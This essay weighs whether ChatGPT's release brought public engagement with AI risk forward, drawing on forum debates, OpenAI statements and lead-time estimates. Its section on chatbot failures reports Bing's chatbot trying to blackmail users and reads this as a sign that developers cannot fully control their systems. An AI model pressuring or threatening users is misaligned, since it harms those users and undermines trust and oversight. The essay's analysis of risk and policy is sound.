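# Whether Public Chatbots Advanced or Delayed Public Engagement with AI Risk

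## The question and the events behind it

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot, or computer program that converses in writing in ordinary language, to the public. Within a year the US Senate had questioned the company's chief executive about the dangers of artificial intelligence, some of the field's best-known scientists had signed a warning about human extinction, and 28 countries and the European Union had agreed a declaration on the safety of the most advanced systems. Much of this discussion concerned AI risk, a broad term for any kind of harm from AI, including fraud, false information and lost jobs. Two far narrower terms are extinction risk and loss of control, the possibility that people can no longer correct or stop advanced systems.

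People disagree about how much of the discussion ChatGPT caused. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), credited first-hand experience of such tools with drawing people into the conversation. Sceptics reply that the attention would have come anyway, because other companies had similar systems. Others suspect that chatbots reduce concern through habituation, as people meet AI in small and apparently harmless steps. All of these are counterfactual claims, and nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, so the evidence can only be indirect. The answer still matters to anyone deciding whether to release a powerful system, because companies give "it helps society prepare" as one reason for doing so.

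### What was new in November 2022

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes a reply by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it to the text. Altman compared it to a phone's auto-complete function on a much larger scale. During training, computers adjust the model until it predicts well across an enormous body of text. A model that has had only this training is awkward to use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the announcement of a later model, it needs carefully worded prompts even to respond to a question with an answer.

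OpenAI had offered GPT-3, a capable language model, since June 2020, but hardly anyone outside the technology industry could use it directly. The company provided it only to approved developers, through an API, which lets one program send requests to another (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI reviewed each developer's product before it could go live. It was especially wary of open-ended products, where a user could type anything and get large amounts of text back, because these were easy to misuse. By September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access (OpenAI, 2020), which was many for a developer product but very few compared with the general public.

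ChatGPT was more or less the product those reviewers had worried about, a free web page where anyone could type anything. OpenAI (2022) had adapted its model from one in the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. To make it conversational, the company had people write sample dialogues, playing both user and assistant. It then had people rank alternative replies and trained the model towards the ones they preferred. This changed the model's manner a good deal, but according to OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement, a model's abilities come mainly from the earlier training on text. The technology therefore preceded its deployment (making a system available for the general public to use, as distinct from training it or selling access to developers) by most of a year. OpenAI described the launch as a step in its "iterative deployment", a policy of releasing successively stronger systems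 so that society can adjust as it goes.

### From the launch to Bletchley

The main events of the following twelve months were these.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview". Some of its staff had a betting pool on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million in five days, according to reporting that Willison (2023) quoted. Within two months it had passed 100 million monthly users, then a record for a web application, as noted in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT, but few have tried* (2023).
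- 7 February 2023: Microsoft (2023) added a chat mode to its search engine, Bing, for a limited number of users at first. It ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft described as more powerful than ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers. On a simulated bar exam it scored around the top tenth of test takers, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth.
- 22 March 2023: This is the date on the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Some accounts date the letter to 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported it in *Fortune* with more than 1,100 signatures.
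- 16 May 2023: A Senate subcommittee heard Altman and two other witnesses. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Josh Hawley remarks that the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman signed, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the prize-winning AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.
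- 1–2 November 2023: Governments including those of the United States and China met at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through misuse or through unintended problems of control.

The pause letter called for a specific halt, and Altman had criticised it for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. The one-sentence extinction statement in May made no demand, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign, as Meyer (2023) observed in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. Meyer also reported that critics had objected to both documents because talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from harms already under way, such as propaganda and bias.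 Someone who holds that view would not count every increase in talk about extinction as a gain for public understanding.

The order of events in the list is equally consistent with ChatGPT's launch having set everything off and with the launch having been the first visible sign of progress that would have caused alarm anyway. VentureBeat (2023) took the first view on the day of the extinction statement, tying that day's headlines directly to ChatGPT's popularity. The pause letter gives this view some support, since its signatories complained of a race in "recent months" to develop and deploy increasingly powerful systems. But the letter's footnotes cite books and papers on the same dangers from well before ChatGPT, so specialists, at least, were already worried before it launched.

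### What counts as public engagement

"Public engagement with AI risk" can mean at least four things: having heard of AI systems, worrying about AI, naming AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction, and taking political action on the issue, for instance by voting, protesting or legislating. A person can do any of these without the others. The evidence that ChatGPT had a large effect is much better for some of them than for others.

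In two American surveys from the spring of 2023, far more people had heard of ChatGPT than named AI as a possible cause of human extinction. In March, when ChatGPT was less than four months old, Pew Research Center asked 10,701 adults about it and found that 58% had heard of it, though only 14% had used it. In April the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tracks public awareness of existential risk, asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI in the question. Twelve per cent named AI or something like it, up from 7% in December 2022, when ChatGPT had been out for a month at most. With 300 respondents, a five-point rise is about the smallest that can be distinguished from chance.

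Some public worry about AI predates ChatGPT. In 2021, Pew found that Americans were more likely to express concern than excitement about the growing use of AI in daily life. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public, describes heavy news coverage of AI risk since ChatGPT's launch but finds little strong evidence that the coverage led to political mobilisation.

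A politician acting on AI may have a different danger in mind from the one a scientist is describing. At the May hearing the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark of Altman's that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal, who was by most measures highly engaged with AI risk, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was the senator's own biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear.

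Because groups differ this much, it helps to ask who became concerned as well as when. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, a Rethink Priorities blog post by the researcher Oliver Guest, defines a risk awareness moment as a point after which concern about extreme risks from AI is so high in a relevant group that extreme measures become possible, "though not inevitable". The relevant group depends on the measure. An agreement between laboratories might need only their leaders to be convinced, while national regulation needs people in government and perhaps the public too. Such a moment could have various causes, such as an AI system failing badly or a book becoming popular. Some groups may never have one, for example if AI advances too fast for the general public to change its mind in time.

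Recognizing AI's power and danger also does not guarantee a response. Countries that all see the danger may still fail to reach an agreement because none trusts the others to keep it, and people who come to see how powerful AI could be may decide that the benefits are worth the risk.

Guest thought that several groups had moved closer to such a moment in the preceding six months, and he pointed to ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4. But he cautioned that the pause letter had 1,404 signatures when he wrote, many from people outside academic computer science, while a single machine-learning conference had drawn 30,000 attendees in 2021. He also did not know what the academics who signed had believed a year earlier. This second limitation matters more for any claim about ChatGPT, because people who signed in March 2023 may have become worried recently or may have been worried before ChatGPT was released.

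### Three different what-ifs

People who disagree about whether the public would have engaged with AI risk without ChatGPT have at least three different imagined worlds in mind.

In the mildest counterfactual, OpenAI does not release ChatGPT in November 2022, but other releases go ahead. The technology still exists by that date and several companies have chatbots in some state of readiness, so the task is to estimate how much later another product would have had the same effect. Bing's chat mode appeared ten weeks after ChatGPT. The delay might be as short as that if Microsoft would have launched on the same day regardless, but it would be longer if ChatGPT's success led Microsoft to launch sooner.

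In a more drastic version, no company offers chatbots to the general public, but development continues in private. GPT-4 is a small example of this. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving the model after developing it, which means that it existed by mid-September 2022. During ChatGPT's first fifteen weeks, then, the public was judging AI by a weaker system than the one OpenAI already had. If such a delay lasted years, it would create an overhang, a gap between what AI systems can do and what people believe they can do, which might later close abruptly. Whether the public would have engaged in such a world depends on leaks, published research, warnings from insiders and accidents. How soon Google could have launched a rival is irrelevant in this version, because Google doesn't release a chatbot either.

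In the third imagined world, the technology itself arrives years later. Public engagement with AI risk probably comes later too, but so do dangerous systems. Showing that ChatGPT brought engagement forward is therefore not enough to show that it left society better prepared. We also need to compare lead time, the time between society's engagement and the arrival of dangerous systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT's release caused engagement in year 1 and that dangerous systems arrive in year 8. Without the release, engagement would have started in year 2, but dangerous systems would have arrived in year 10 because the field would have had less money and less rivalry. In this example, the release brought engagement forward by a year but cut the lead time from eight years to seven.

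The three are easy to mix, sometimes within a single argument. In the discussion under *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, one commenter denied OpenAI any credit for sounding the alarm because ChatGPT "was on the tech tree already" and would have come at some point. The same commenter blamed OpenAI for using up time that the world needed, believing that AI progress is limited more by ideas than by computing power and that OpenAI had stirred up interest in the ideas. The commenter was judging credit against a world where somebody else releases a chatbot, but blame against one where the whole field moves more slowly. Both judgements could be right, but the reason for denying credit also weakens the case for blame, because if a rival's chatbot was about to draw the same public attention, it would probably have drawn much the same money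 and talent into AI.

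## The case that public release brought attention forward

People who credit ChatGPT with bringing public engagement forward usually have a chain of events like this one in mind:

1. Anyone can try the system, where previously only approved developers could.
2. Its abilities make far more powerful AI believable.
3. Its visible failures make the difficulty of controlling AI concrete.
4. Politicians and officials can take up the subject without looking foolish.
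5. Rules on AI that had no chance before become possible.

Every step depends on an assumption about how people react, and the assumptions become more doubtful further down the list.

### From a web page to a law

The case starts with public access, because capable technology alone had not drawn much attention. Developers had been using GPT-3 for more than two years before ChatGPT's release without much of the public noticing. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled that he had been working since the summer of 2022 on ways to detect AI-written text, in order to hinder cheating and mass-produced propaganda. He wrote that the rest of the world "suddenly noticed" the problem in December, after ChatGPT's release.

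Paul Christiano, who led a research team at OpenAI until early 2021, explained the reaction in a similar way in the discussion under his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the latest change in training method had improved quality only modestly. He gave more weight to OpenAI's decisions to train ChatGPT to talk directly with users and to make it easy to access, when most people had not noticed how good language models had become. This explanation assumes that trying a system changes minds in a way that reading about it does not. That is plausible for people who tried ChatGPT, but few American adults had done so by March 2023, so most of the public still knew it only second-hand.

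To believe in more powerful AI, people who use a chatbot also have to picture its successors. A commenter on Andrew Critch's post *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* called ChatGPT by far the best thing to happen to discussion of extinction risk since the Sequences, the essays from which the forum LessWrong grew. The commenter wrote that a vast number of people had stopped seeing AI as "pure science fiction" and now saw it as "actually a thing". Before that, one could plausibly argue that nothing would convince the public until dangerous AI was too close for a response to help.

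Forecasters did come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the all-round intellectual ability of an educated person, much sooner. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Ross Andersen's 2023 profile of Altman for *The Atlantic*, reported that the median forecast for AGI's arrival on the prediction site Metaculus had moved from about 2050 to about 2026 in three and a half years. But that period also includes the release of GPT-3, and people who make such forecasts follow the field closely. An ordinary user could just as easily conclude that AI is a handy tool for writing letters. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman recalled that the world took notice of ChatGPT "and then much more" of GPT-4, and that AGI stopped seeming a crazy idea only then. If he is right, GPT-4's greater ability was an important reason people began to take AGI seriously.

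Critch judged that OpenAI had reduced extinction risk on balance, mainly by releasing products in a "sufficiently helpful-yet-fallible form" for society to discuss AI in concrete terms. On this argument, the products had to be useful enough to interest people and flawed enough to hint at trouble. Critch also thought that critics were picking on OpenAI because its products and statements were so easy to examine. He feared that this would teach other companies to be less open and leave the world less aware of the danger.

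Chatbot failures bring attention to AI risk forward only if people read them as signs that developers cannot fully control what they build. Some people did, including Erik Hoel, who in *I am Bing, and I am evil* (2023) took the behaviour of Microsoft's new chatbot as the best demonstration that recent AI systems were not safe. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that Bing's chatbot had tried to blackmail its users, but it harmed nobody and "everyone laughed that off". Some observers also guessed that Bing had received less of the training that makes a chatbot polite, in which case its outbursts were a poor guide to deeper problems of control.

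Readers of Critch's post pointed out that if failures educate the public, Microsoft would deserve more praise than OpenAI, because Bing behaved much worse. The commenter who had praised ChatGPT replied that a company that visibly tries to be careful and still fails is more worrying than one that has hardly tried. That is a reasonable guess about how people think, but the commenter admitted to not having asked any laypeople. Critch wanted federal agencies to sanction Microsoft for reckless deployment, so he clearly did not think that releasing an alarming product was always good for the public.

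Officials took up the subject. When Altman toured the world in the spring of 2023, he had planned to meet OpenAI's users, but by June he had talked with more than ten heads of state and government. According to Andersen, they asked what would become of their countries' economies, cultures and politics. These are questions about AI risk in the broad sense. Officials also heard about extinction-level dangers. In December 2023 Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, addressed a Senate forum with "a specific focus on catastrophic risk" (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, 2023).

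The last step, from respectability to rules, is the weakest. It assumes that attention lasts long enough for legislators to act, and that they act on this danger rather than a related one. Critch valued public release because he thought it improved humanity's odds, but he still considered them poor. He put the chance of surviving the next fifty years at under 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI, and at only about 20% overall, because he thought an adequate effort was unlikely.

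### OpenAI's reasons for iterative deployment

OpenAI gave its fullest early account of iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023. It argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI also wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning without real-world experience was very difficult. A series of smaller releases, it argued, would reduce the number of situations in which society has only one chance to get things right. The company said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of release, such as "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits.

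Altman told *The Atlantic* that OpenAI could have spent five more years building in private, and "we would have had something jaw-dropping". The public would then have had no chance to prepare for the shock, an outcome he found "deeply unpleasant to imagine". ChatGPT's release looks very good compared with that scenario, but the scenario is hard to accept because it requires every other company to keep quiet too, and OpenAI's own staff not to leak. In March 2024 Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI "is not a good company at keeping secrets".

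In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* restated the company's reasons for releasing its systems. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap, which people could prepare for only by practising on present systems, treating them with more caution than their abilities warranted. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model. It now expects a "continuous" world, where AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems and developers learn how to make the next system safe by deploying the current one. The company called ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test" because people who expected a leap thought it had set safety back, while those who expected continuous progress thought it was a chance to learn.

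The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), objected that this misses what ChatGPT mainly did, which was to set off interest and spending across the industry, bring OpenAI money and attention, and help turn it into a product company. People can argue about whether those effects were good, but the answer hardly depends on whether progress comes smoothly or in jumps. He is right, because someone who expects perfectly smooth progress can still regret a release that made it faster.

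The GPT-2 release also differed less from iterative deployment than OpenAI suggested. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting its safety history. OpenAI had released part of GPT-2 first and the whole model months later. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment should work this way, because a developer can test whether a system is harmful while still able to withdraw it.

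### The overhang argument

Christiano's post contains a more general argument against holding useful AI back. He was defending reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method he had worked on at OpenAI, which was used to train ChatGPT on people's rankings of its replies. Critics had complained that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so hastens dangerous systems.

He argued that if developers avoid making their systems useful, people will keep underestimating what AI can do, so companies will invest less and progress will slow for a while. But the underlying abilities will still be there. When somebody eventually reveals them, people will realise their mistake and invest heavily from a low starting point, and change will come faster and more abruptly than it would have otherwise. He would rather training a transformative AI system cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because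 spending could rise much more suddenly if the cost were lower. He also believed that most of the valuable safety research will happen once researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, which makes early delay less valuable than late delay.

Christiano concluded that these effects "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down, so on his account delay still buys a little time. He wrote that ChatGPT had such an impact because people's perceptions of language models were so far from reality, and that this gap would have closed anyway, probably with GPT-4 if not before. If GPT-4 would have closed it on its actual release date, ChatGPT closed it only fifteen weeks early. Christiano did not endorse ChatGPT's release. He said it was reasonable to regard it as "a really destructive decision", though he rejected a critic's estimate of how much investment it had caused.

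How much an overhang matters depends on what limits AI progress. The commenter under Critch's post who blamed OpenAI for using up time illustrated this with two deliberately oversimplified models. In the first, only the price of computing power matters, so dangerous AI arrives when computers become cheap enough, whatever any company does. Releasing intermediate systems early is then purely beneficial, because it brings the warning forward without hastening the danger. In the second, only new ideas matter, so an impressive product hastens the danger as well as the warning by attracting people to the ideas behind it. The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second model.

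*Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, a post on the same forum, describes OpenAI's strategy as deploying early to gain lead time. The overhang argument somewhat supports this strategy, because it suggests that part of the speed-up from an early release would have come later anyway.

Christiano's point about research is a weaker argument for ChatGPT's release than his point about perception. Another participant in the discussion under Critch's post noted that safety researchers were already doing good work on OpenAI's earlier models, which they could access but the average citizen could not. The researchers did not need a free website to do that work. If ChatGPT made an important difference, it was by bringing everyone else's beliefs about the models closer to what the models could do.

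### Release and then wait

Alexander accepted OpenAI's premise that gradual change is better and asked why the company did not act on it. A developer who wanted society to adjust would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. Instead, OpenAI had helped Microsoft launch Bing's chatbot within months of ChatGPT, and GPT-4 was on its way. He wrote that nobody thought society had "even partially adapted" to any of these. In his view, OpenAI was gradual only in that it did not do years of research in secret and then publish it all at once, and many other plans would be better.

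OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published in April, could serve as an answer to Alexander's objection. It describes months of testing before GPT-4's release and accepts that future systems might need longer. But the public could not get used to GPT-4 before it was released, so this testing does not replace the pause Alexander wanted after each release.

Alexander offered better replies, guessing at what people in the industry might be thinking. One is that if responsible developers are two years ahead of less careful rivals, they can use that lead to slow down for two years only once, and should save the pause for when AI is dangerous enough to be worth studying. Alexander doubted that any such lead existed, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months. Three years later, in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026),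 he added that the prospect of better AI next year "always argues for waiting a year", until it is too late.

Another possible reply is that fast research now uses up the easy improvements, so later progress has to wait for more computing power, which grows slowly and visibly. Otherwise a future AI system might discover the easy improvements itself and leap ahead unnoticed. Alexander doubted this reply because the safety researchers he had talked to were already busy with existing models and would have liked time to understand them before the next generation came out.

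The reply most relevant to public engagement is that an early release could act as a fire alarm. Under this argument, an AI system will at some point do something frightening, perhaps kill a few people, and governments will respond. It would be far better for that to happen five years before superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) than five months before. Alexander thought this relied on too many people acting well, since governments would have to react sensibly and companies would have to become more careful just as their products became more lucrative. The argument also gives a reason to release something early, but not much reason to release something stronger every few months afterwards. It fits Alexander's plan of releasing and then waiting at least as well as it fits what OpenAI did.

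Altman conceded part of this in March 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "shock updates to the world", and that if people still felt sudden leaps, "we're somehow missing the mark". He suggested releasing "even more iteratively", which would make each step smaller but would not leave more time between steps. An opinion piece in The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, had already argued that "gradual iterative deployment" does not mean much on close inspection, especially as a way of dealing with safety.

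By Mowshowitz's stricter test, iterative deployment is worthwhile only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop. By late 2026 the leading companies were at least discussing this. On ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman would let those limits rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow, which is fairly close to Alexander's scheme. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made a more definite but much smaller promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on making later models more capable. Olle Häggström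 (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the offer was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. The pause applies to Anthropic's internal research and gives the public no extra time with a released model.

### What OpenAI intended and what happened

One sceptic on LessWrong asked whether anyone at OpenAI had said that waking the public up was a reason for its release schedule, and suspected that people had come up with this reason afterwards.

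The company's own recollections support the suspicion. OpenAI's staff did not expect the reaction to ChatGPT, so they could not have launched it to cause that reaction. John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher, thought ChatGPT would gain a following but not "this level of mainstream popularity", according to interviews that Willison (2025) quoted. Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, wrote that the company had always known some moment would set off the AI revolution, and that "to our surprise, it turned out to be this".

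Defenders answered the sceptic by quoting *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which discusses giving people and policymakers time. But OpenAI published that document nearly three months after launching ChatGPT, which was already famous by then. Altman's interview with *The Atlantic* came later still, and in 2024 he told Fridman that releasing models step by step gets the world "to take AGI seriously".

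OpenAI's policy of learning from use through iterative deployment predates ChatGPT's success, however, since the launch announcement already mentioned it. In March 2022 OpenAI wrote that two years of real-world use had taught it things about language models that it could not have learned otherwise, including that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. There is much less evidence for the larger claim that OpenAI released ChatGPT to alert the world. The closest is Altman's recollection in *Reflections*, written two years after the release, that a demo would "show people something important about the future".

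OpenAI's motive matters when deciding how far to trust the company the next time it says a release will help society prepare. It doesn't affect whether this release brought engagement forward, which could have happened whether or not OpenAI intended it. If anything, the surprise inside OpenAI is mild evidence for Christiano's view that perceptions lagged far behind reality. Sandhini Agarwal, another OpenAI employee whom Willison quoted, said that people who work on the models all the time forget how surprising they can be to outsiders. If the people who built ChatGPT did not foresee a mass audience for it, executives elsewhere with similar models may not have foreseen one either, and they would have had less reason to hurry to release a substitute.

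## The case that attention would have come anyway

ChatGPT's defenders say that people tried it, began to take AI more seriously, and made it respectable for politicians to do the same. A sceptic can accept all of this and still think that the release made little difference, because another product might have had the same effect a little later. In that case, ChatGPT only made the change happen slightly sooner.

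A reader made this point about OpenAI in the discussion under *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, passing on an argument from a private chat. The person who came up with it, whom the reader did not name, distinguished the good things that follow from a release from the difference the release makes. The example was GPT-4, but the reasoning applies equally to ChatGPT:

1. The release scared the public, and the scare was useful.
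2. Without the release, some later product would have scared the public about as much.
3. Without the release, companies would have raced each other less, so AI would have progressed more slowly.
4. The scare would therefore have come later on the calendar, but no later relative to the progress of AI.

The conclusion is that the release earns no credit for the scare, while it still deserves blame for the race.

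The fourth step follows from the others only if the two delays are about equal. The argument's inventor only asked people to suppose that they were, and called it "plausibly" true that the public's fear would have been the same either way, but described the effect on the race as "definitely" real. That last claim seems too confident, since a rival's launch that scared the public would probably have started a race as well.

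### What a release does to lead time

The argument is easier to check with symbols. Let E be the date when society engages with AI risk and D the date when dangerous systems arrive, so that lead time is D − E. Suppose a release brings engagement forward by *e* weeks and dangerous systems forward by *d* weeks. Lead time is then

(D − d) − (E − e) = (D − E) + (e − d)

and the release has gained society *e* − *d* weeks. The argument from the private chat describes the case where *e* equals *d*, so nothing is gained. It is as if your phone call woke your friend ten minutes early and also made the friend's train leave ten minutes early.

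*e* depends on how soon something else would have alarmed people. The reader who passed on the argument agreed with its framing and agreed that OpenAI had probably sped up AI overall, but guessed that Google and others were only about six months from their own releases. That would make *e* about 26 weeks.

The discussion also left out a limit on *d*. If a rival's launch six months later would have set off the same rush of money and talent, everything after the rush would have happened at most six months later, and probably less than that, since research would have continued in the meantime. So *d* can exceed *e* only if the later rush would also have been weaker, for instance because Google had a search business to protect and, by launching first, would have provoked less rivalry than OpenAI and Microsoft did. Someone who thinks ChatGPT's release reduced society's lead time, but accepts that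 a rival would soon have caused the same alarm, needs to believe that the later rush would have been weaker.

### Computing power or ideas

How close *d* comes to *e* depends on what limits AI progress. The commenter who denied OpenAI credit because ChatGPT was already "on the tech tree" had offered two deliberately unrealistic models, one in which progress depends only on the price of computing power and one in which it depends only on ideas.

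If AGI's arrival date depends only on computing power, no release can change it, so *d* is zero and every week of earlier warning is a week gained. Researchers also get to study intermediate systems sooner.

If only ideas matter, the field must make a series of advances, roughly in order, to reach AGI. The commenter's examples included the transformer (the design behind modern language models), RLHF, and the jump in scale from GPT-2 to GPT-3. On this view, OpenAI brought AGI closer by making one of these advances itself, when it bet on a much larger model, and by showing everyone else what was possible, which drew more people into the field.

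ChatGPT's release could do harm only in the second way. The underlying model had existed for most of a year, and putting it on a web page took very little new science. The idea-driven model is therefore a much better argument against OpenAI's research than against its decision to release ChatGPT. Showing people what is possible still matters, though, and an enormously popular product does it better than a technical paper.

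The commenter admitted that money and ideas can partly replace each other, since a laboratory with a worse method can compensate with more computing power. The commenter still leaned towards the idea-driven model and concluded that OpenAI had mostly done harm.

This led to a dispute about blame. Critch had accused OpenAI's critics of "shooting the messenger". The commenter thought that praising OpenAI for sounding the alarm was the same mistake in reverse, because OpenAI had helped to create the bad situation it was being thanked for revealing. The commenter also thought OpenAI deserved no special credit for releasing its models instead of keeping them as laboratory curiosities, since it had an impressive and useful technology and an obvious financial interest in selling it, and most companies in its place would have done the same. The commenter noted that Google had not released PaLM, probably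 the most powerful language model at one point, as a product, but did not expect Google's restraint to last.

The commenter did credit OpenAI for things another company might not have done, such as writing its charter and deciding not to publish GPT-4's technical details. The commenter compared OpenAI with a random draw from all the companies that might have ended up in its position, and placed it at perhaps the 90th percentile. This is a sensible way to assign credit if you think somebody would have released a public chatbot anyway. But it judges the company rather than the release, and a below-average company could still have made a release that gained society time.

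### Christiano and Habryka on the cost of the release

The most careful attempt to estimate *d* was a discussion in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in early 2023. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Paul Christiano thought this estimate was far too high.

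Christiano had two objections. One was that Habryka's way of assigning causes would explain more variation in AI spending than there was. OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest, decisions by Google's leadership and the surprising effectiveness of transformers had all arguably raised spending. If each got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would be many times the actual variation.

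He also thought Habryka was ignoring replaceability. Sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out, people would have noticed how good language models were, so much of the money would have arrived anyway. He suggested asking instead how much spending the release had brought forward, and by how long, since a billion dollars that Microsoft spends in 2023 instead of 2024 is not an extra billion.

OpenAI's critics deny the company credit for alerting the public by arguing that the attention would have come anyway, while Christiano was using the same argument to reduce the blame.

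Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending by large companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought that about half of this could vary from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. By that estimate, $50–125 billion depended on products, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that amount. This did not seem to him like a lot for the most successful AI product so far.

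Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. He was "probably happy to agree" with a figure of $10 billion, which is only 2–5% of that total. He also took back part of his first objection, because separate influences on spending partly cancel out. If a hundred independent influences each raise or lower spending by $10 billion, their combined effect is typically about $100 billion (10 × √100), rather than $1,000 billion. Many causes could therefore be as large as the one Habryka had proposed.

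Another participant thought Habryka's totals were inflated. The participant calculated that a large technology company spending $50 billion a year on AI would be paying for about 55,000 people and their equipment, when such companies employed only 100,000–200,000 people in total. The participant guessed that the major companies would together spend about $50 billion in 2023. If this is right and ChatGPT's effect was $10 billion, the effect was a much larger share of spending than 2–5%, and Christiano's concession would have been too small. But a lower total is also a reason to lower the $10 billion estimate.

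The remaining disagreement was about how much a given increase in investment would speed up AGI. Christiano guessed that a 2–5% increase would bring AGI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, so it should count perhaps three to five times as much. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, which raises the average even if it is unlikely. He said the two estimates were not "enormously far away" from each other. Christiano had earlier attributed their differences to his general tendency to think that fundamentals decide how a technology develops, while Habryka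 gives more weight to chance and particular decisions.

They also disagreed about how hard ChatGPT would have been to replace. Habryka thought that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that the only other laboratory trying to advance AI that had been set up to use it was Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. Christiano thought that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that training it to imitate good sample dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

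When Bing's chatbot appeared and behaved badly, Habryka took it as evidence that RLHF had done harm. One outside guess was that Microsoft had used the next best alternative to RLHF, and Habryka called the result "economically unviable". If he was right, a rival without RLHF could not have made its own ChatGPT just by putting its best model on a web page. That would make *e* larger, so Habryka's argument against RLHF also makes ChatGPT's release look more important as a warning.

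### Putting the guesses together

With *e* at 26 weeks, the release gained society 22 to 25 weeks on Christiano's estimate of *d* and 10 to 18 weeks on Habryka's.

But 26 weeks is someone else's guess. If GPT-4 would have drawn public attention instead, as Christiano thought, and would still have come out on the same date, then *e* is only 15 weeks.

| What would have alarmed people instead | Gain if *d* is 1–4 weeks (Christiano) | Gain if *d* is 8–16 weeks (Habryka) |
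|---|---|---|
| A rival's chatbot, 26 weeks later | 22 to 25 weeks | 10 to 18 weeks |
| GPT-4, 15 weeks later | 11 to 14 weeks | −1 to 7 weeks |

Only the bottom right-hand cell includes a loss, of one week. All the numbers are guesses by people arguing on a forum. Christiano and Habryka made theirs early in 2023, before anyone could know how much companies would spend. They were also estimating the effect on when AGI arrives, and AI may become dangerous at a different time. I would not put much weight on any particular cell, but the sizes are informative, because people who disagreed strongly about whether ChatGPT's release was destructive were arguing about a few months at most when they wrote down numbers.

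Habryka was less concerned about a difference of weeks than about ChatGPT drawing more companies into the field. He thought regulation would be much harder to pass with both Microsoft and Google betting heavily on AI. Another participant replied that very large companies often welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. This participant also expected the sudden run of new AI products to worry ordinary people and make them more supportive of regulation.

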